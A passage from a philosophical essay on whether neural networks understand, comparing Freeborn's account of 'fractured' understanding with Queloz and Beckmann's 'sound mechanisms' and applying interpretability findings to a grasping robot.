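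Predicting orbits doesn't require Newton's law. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with a force. Freeborn uses the two men to illustrate degrees of understanding. So the network's failure to recover the law doesn't show that it understood nothing about orbits. The changing formula is stronger evidence against understanding, because it suggests that the network had no single account of the force that applied to every solar system.

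The network may still have learned something more general and failed to use it for the new task. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained another network on taxi routes in Manhattan. It nearly always proposed legal turns, but its routes implied streets that could not exist, and it did badly when they forced it to take detours. They concluded that it had not come close to recovering the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and André Freitas later examined the same network and report that it contains an accurate map, but loses track of the taxi's position on unfamiliar routes and then makes illegal turns. If they are right, Vafa and colleagues misidentified the fault from the network's behaviour, though the later analysis was still forthcoming in September 2026. Someone would have to examine the orbit network in the same way to find out whether it has a similar fault.

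### When one ability is no longer evidence of another

A person who can explain how to add two-digit numbers can usually also add them and spot a mistake in someone else's sum. We therefore treat one of these abilities as evidence of the others. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this inference is unsafe for language models, because separate mechanisms may support each ability. They call such models "polyphonic", after music with several independent parts. They suggest that when GPT-4o broke the rhyme scheme it had just explained, it may have had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it.

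For the same reason, we can't safely infer from a failure that a model lacks understanding. Language models are less likely to accept a valid argument if its content is absurd, such as "All apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions." Researchers found a circuit that evaluates the logical form correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to the content outweigh it. In another study, models failed to balance brackets because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

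People who inspect networks can make similar mistakes. If they find a circuit that does a task properly, they may assume that the model is guessing whenever that circuit is inactive, although another circuit may be doing the task. They may also take a crude shortcut as evidence that the model doesn't understand, when the shortcut may be one part of a reliable method, like the estimate of 92.

Queloz and Beckmann propose a new definition to avoid these mistakes. They call a mechanism "sound" for a task to the extent that its internal states reflect what matters in the subject and it uses them to reach correct results reliably. A model understands what it is doing in a given case if it has a sound mechanism, the case activates that mechanism, the model applies it correctly, and the mechanism controls the output. The mechanism may combine several crude parts and may differ from case to case.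 They also distinguish the depth of a model's understanding (how accurate and general its sound mechanisms are) from its hold (how reliably those mechanisms control what the model does). The bracket models, for example, had a sound mechanism that had almost no hold on their output.

### Whether we can do without the word

Queloz and Beckmann argue that accepting all these findings while refusing to say that a model understands anything is an unstable position. They imagine a doctor who must decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis of a puzzling case. Saying that the model only multiplies matrices doesn't help her decide, because that is equally true when its diagnosis is absurd. If she says that it only matches patterns, she still has to separate patterns that follow the causes of a disease from patterns that follow the wording of medical texts.

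She also can't rely on the model's past success. A model that scores 95% on a medical test may be using shortcuts, and she would have to know what disease the patient has to tell which past cases resemble this one. So she has to ask what produced the answer. She will want to know whether the model responds to the factors that make a difference, whether its answers fit together, and whether it would still be right if irrelevant details changed. Philosophers use the same questions to explain what understanding is, so Queloz and Beckmann conclude that she has reintroduced the concept of understanding under another name.

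The argument works against the view that describing the mathematics is enough, but it is less convincing as a defence of the word "understanding". A doctor deciding whether to trust a blood test may also ask whether it responds to the disease or to something that often accompanies it, and whether it works for unusual patients. She does not conclude that the test understands the disease. A model's answers are far more varied, so there is more to ask about it, but that alone doesn't turn questions about reliability into questions about understanding.

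We could also apply McDermott's test and call a sound mechanism G0034. The doctor could still ask whether G0034 produced the diagnosis, and the answer would help her just as much. Queloz and Beckmann can reply that this supports their view, since they claim only that the doctor needs a concept that serves some of the same purposes as "understanding". But a reader told that the model "understands" preeclampsia will probably also assume that it can explain the disease and notice errors about it, and Queloz and Beckmann warn against those inferences.

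### Real but fractured understanding

Freeborn's definition is meant for neural networks in general. A system understands some property of a subject if it meets four conditions:

1. It contains a model of part of the subject.
2. That model tracks the property without merely memorising cases.
3. Stable links connect the model to the subject, such as a camera at one end and a rule for turning scores into answers at the other.
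4. The system can use the model to work out approximately correct predictions.

The second condition relies on Dennett's idea that a real pattern allows a description shorter than a full list of the data. The pattern also has to hold for the subject being learned, not only for the training examples, since a classifier that relies on tags in photographs has compressed its data too. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) contrasts Kepler's ellipses with a stenographer's shorthand. Both shorten a record of planetary positions, but only the ellipses help anyone understand how the planets move.

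On this basis, Freeborn argues that networks often have real understanding, but that it is usually "fractured", made up of rules that work locally and don't follow from a few general principles. He says this happens because a large network can fit its data with many different patchworks of local rules, training by small improvements tends to find one of these first, and once errors are rare there is little pressure to replace it. Modular addition is an exception because the task had a simple rule to find and weight decay kept up the pressure to replace the patchwork.

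People can also build the missing structure into a network. Freeborn trained a network on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars to predict the planet's position in the sky from the date. It fitted the observations but contained no account of the orbit. He then built a second version restricted to elliptical orbits. It gave an eccentricity (a measure of how far an ellipse departs from a circle) of 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. Freeborn acknowledges that much of the credit may belong to the person who put in the ellipses.

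Queloz and Beckmann object to the word "fractured" because it suggests that something has broken, whereas several parallel mechanisms can make a model more robust. This is partly a dispute over a label. More importantly, they define understanding by what produced a particular answer, while Freeborn defines it by what a system is able to track. Suppose a model has a sound method for adding but answers one question with a lucky shortcut. It can still count as understanding addition on Freeborn's account, but on Queloz and Beckmann's it did not understand what it was doing in that case.

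Freeborn's definition is also rather easy to satisfy. In another of his examples, a network learns to estimate a quantity at each point in space, and the points where the quantity is zero form the surface of a ring. Nobody specified that a ring has one hole, but the learned surface has exactly one, and Freeborn concludes that the network understands this property. A plaster cast of a doughnut also has one hole. Freeborn would answer that a cast can't predict anything, but the network doesn't count holes either; a separate program extracts the surface and counts them. Under his fourth condition, it matters whether the extraction program is part of the system or the investigator's tool, but he describes it one way in one place and the other way in another.

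### What a new definition can settle

Freeborn says he isn't analysing the ordinary concept of understanding, and Queloz and Beckmann set out to revise it. Neither definition can therefore settle by itself whether a machine understands in the ordinary sense. A pocket calculator seems to satisfy both definitions, because its internal states mirror numbers, its circuits follow the rules of addition, and those circuits control what it displays. Yet few people would say that it understands addition. Requiring that a system learned its procedure, as Dretske might, would exclude the calculator, but neither definition includes that requirement.

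The findings still help us judge whether a network understands in the ordinary sense. We stop saying that a student understands algebra when we discover that she memorised the answers, and researchers can discover the same thing about a network by inspecting it. They can also distinguish Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply, from one that works out its replies, even if the replies are identical. People who accept Searle's argument will still deny that the network understands. For everyone else, finding a general procedure removes one common reason for denying that a system understands, but it doesn't show whether the system can connect that procedure with anything else.

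### From language models to the gripper

Most of these findings come from small or older language models. Queloz and Beckmann treat them as proof of what such networks can form, and accept that nobody can fully trace the largest models. Applying the findings to a grasping robot requires a further inference, because the 2018 grasping network was not a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In a transformer, every layer adds its results to a shared store of activity, which Queloz and Beckmann suggest makes parallel mechanisms more likely. The findings may carry over better to recent robots that use vision-language-action models, since these are usually built on transformers.

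The tasks also differ. Researchers recognised the circle procedure because they already knew the mathematics of addition and could compare the network with it. No comparable formula exists for picking up household objects, and since Pinto and Gupta's network outperformed common-sense rules, a few simple principles may not be enough. If so, a network could be very good at grasping without containing a procedure as simple as the one for addition.

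Freeborn's closest example is a physicist who catches a ball without solving Newton's equations. He thinks her brain has picked up regularities in how balls move, and he counts this as tacit understanding. By the same standard, the 2018 robot plausibly understands which grips will hold, since its network predicts this for objects it has never seen. This is much narrower than understanding why a bottle is easier to grip on its side.

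Researchers could look for the wider achievement by tracing what makes the network favour tipping a bottle. They might find features for the bottle's width and for whether it is upright, and they could suppress the second to see whether the robot stops tipping. To represent why tipping helps, the network would also have to relate the bottle's width to the span of the gripper's fingers. But if the span was always the same in training, the network could learn which widths were too large without representing the span. If an engineer then fitted a wider gripper, the robot might keep tipping bottles that it could now pick up upright.
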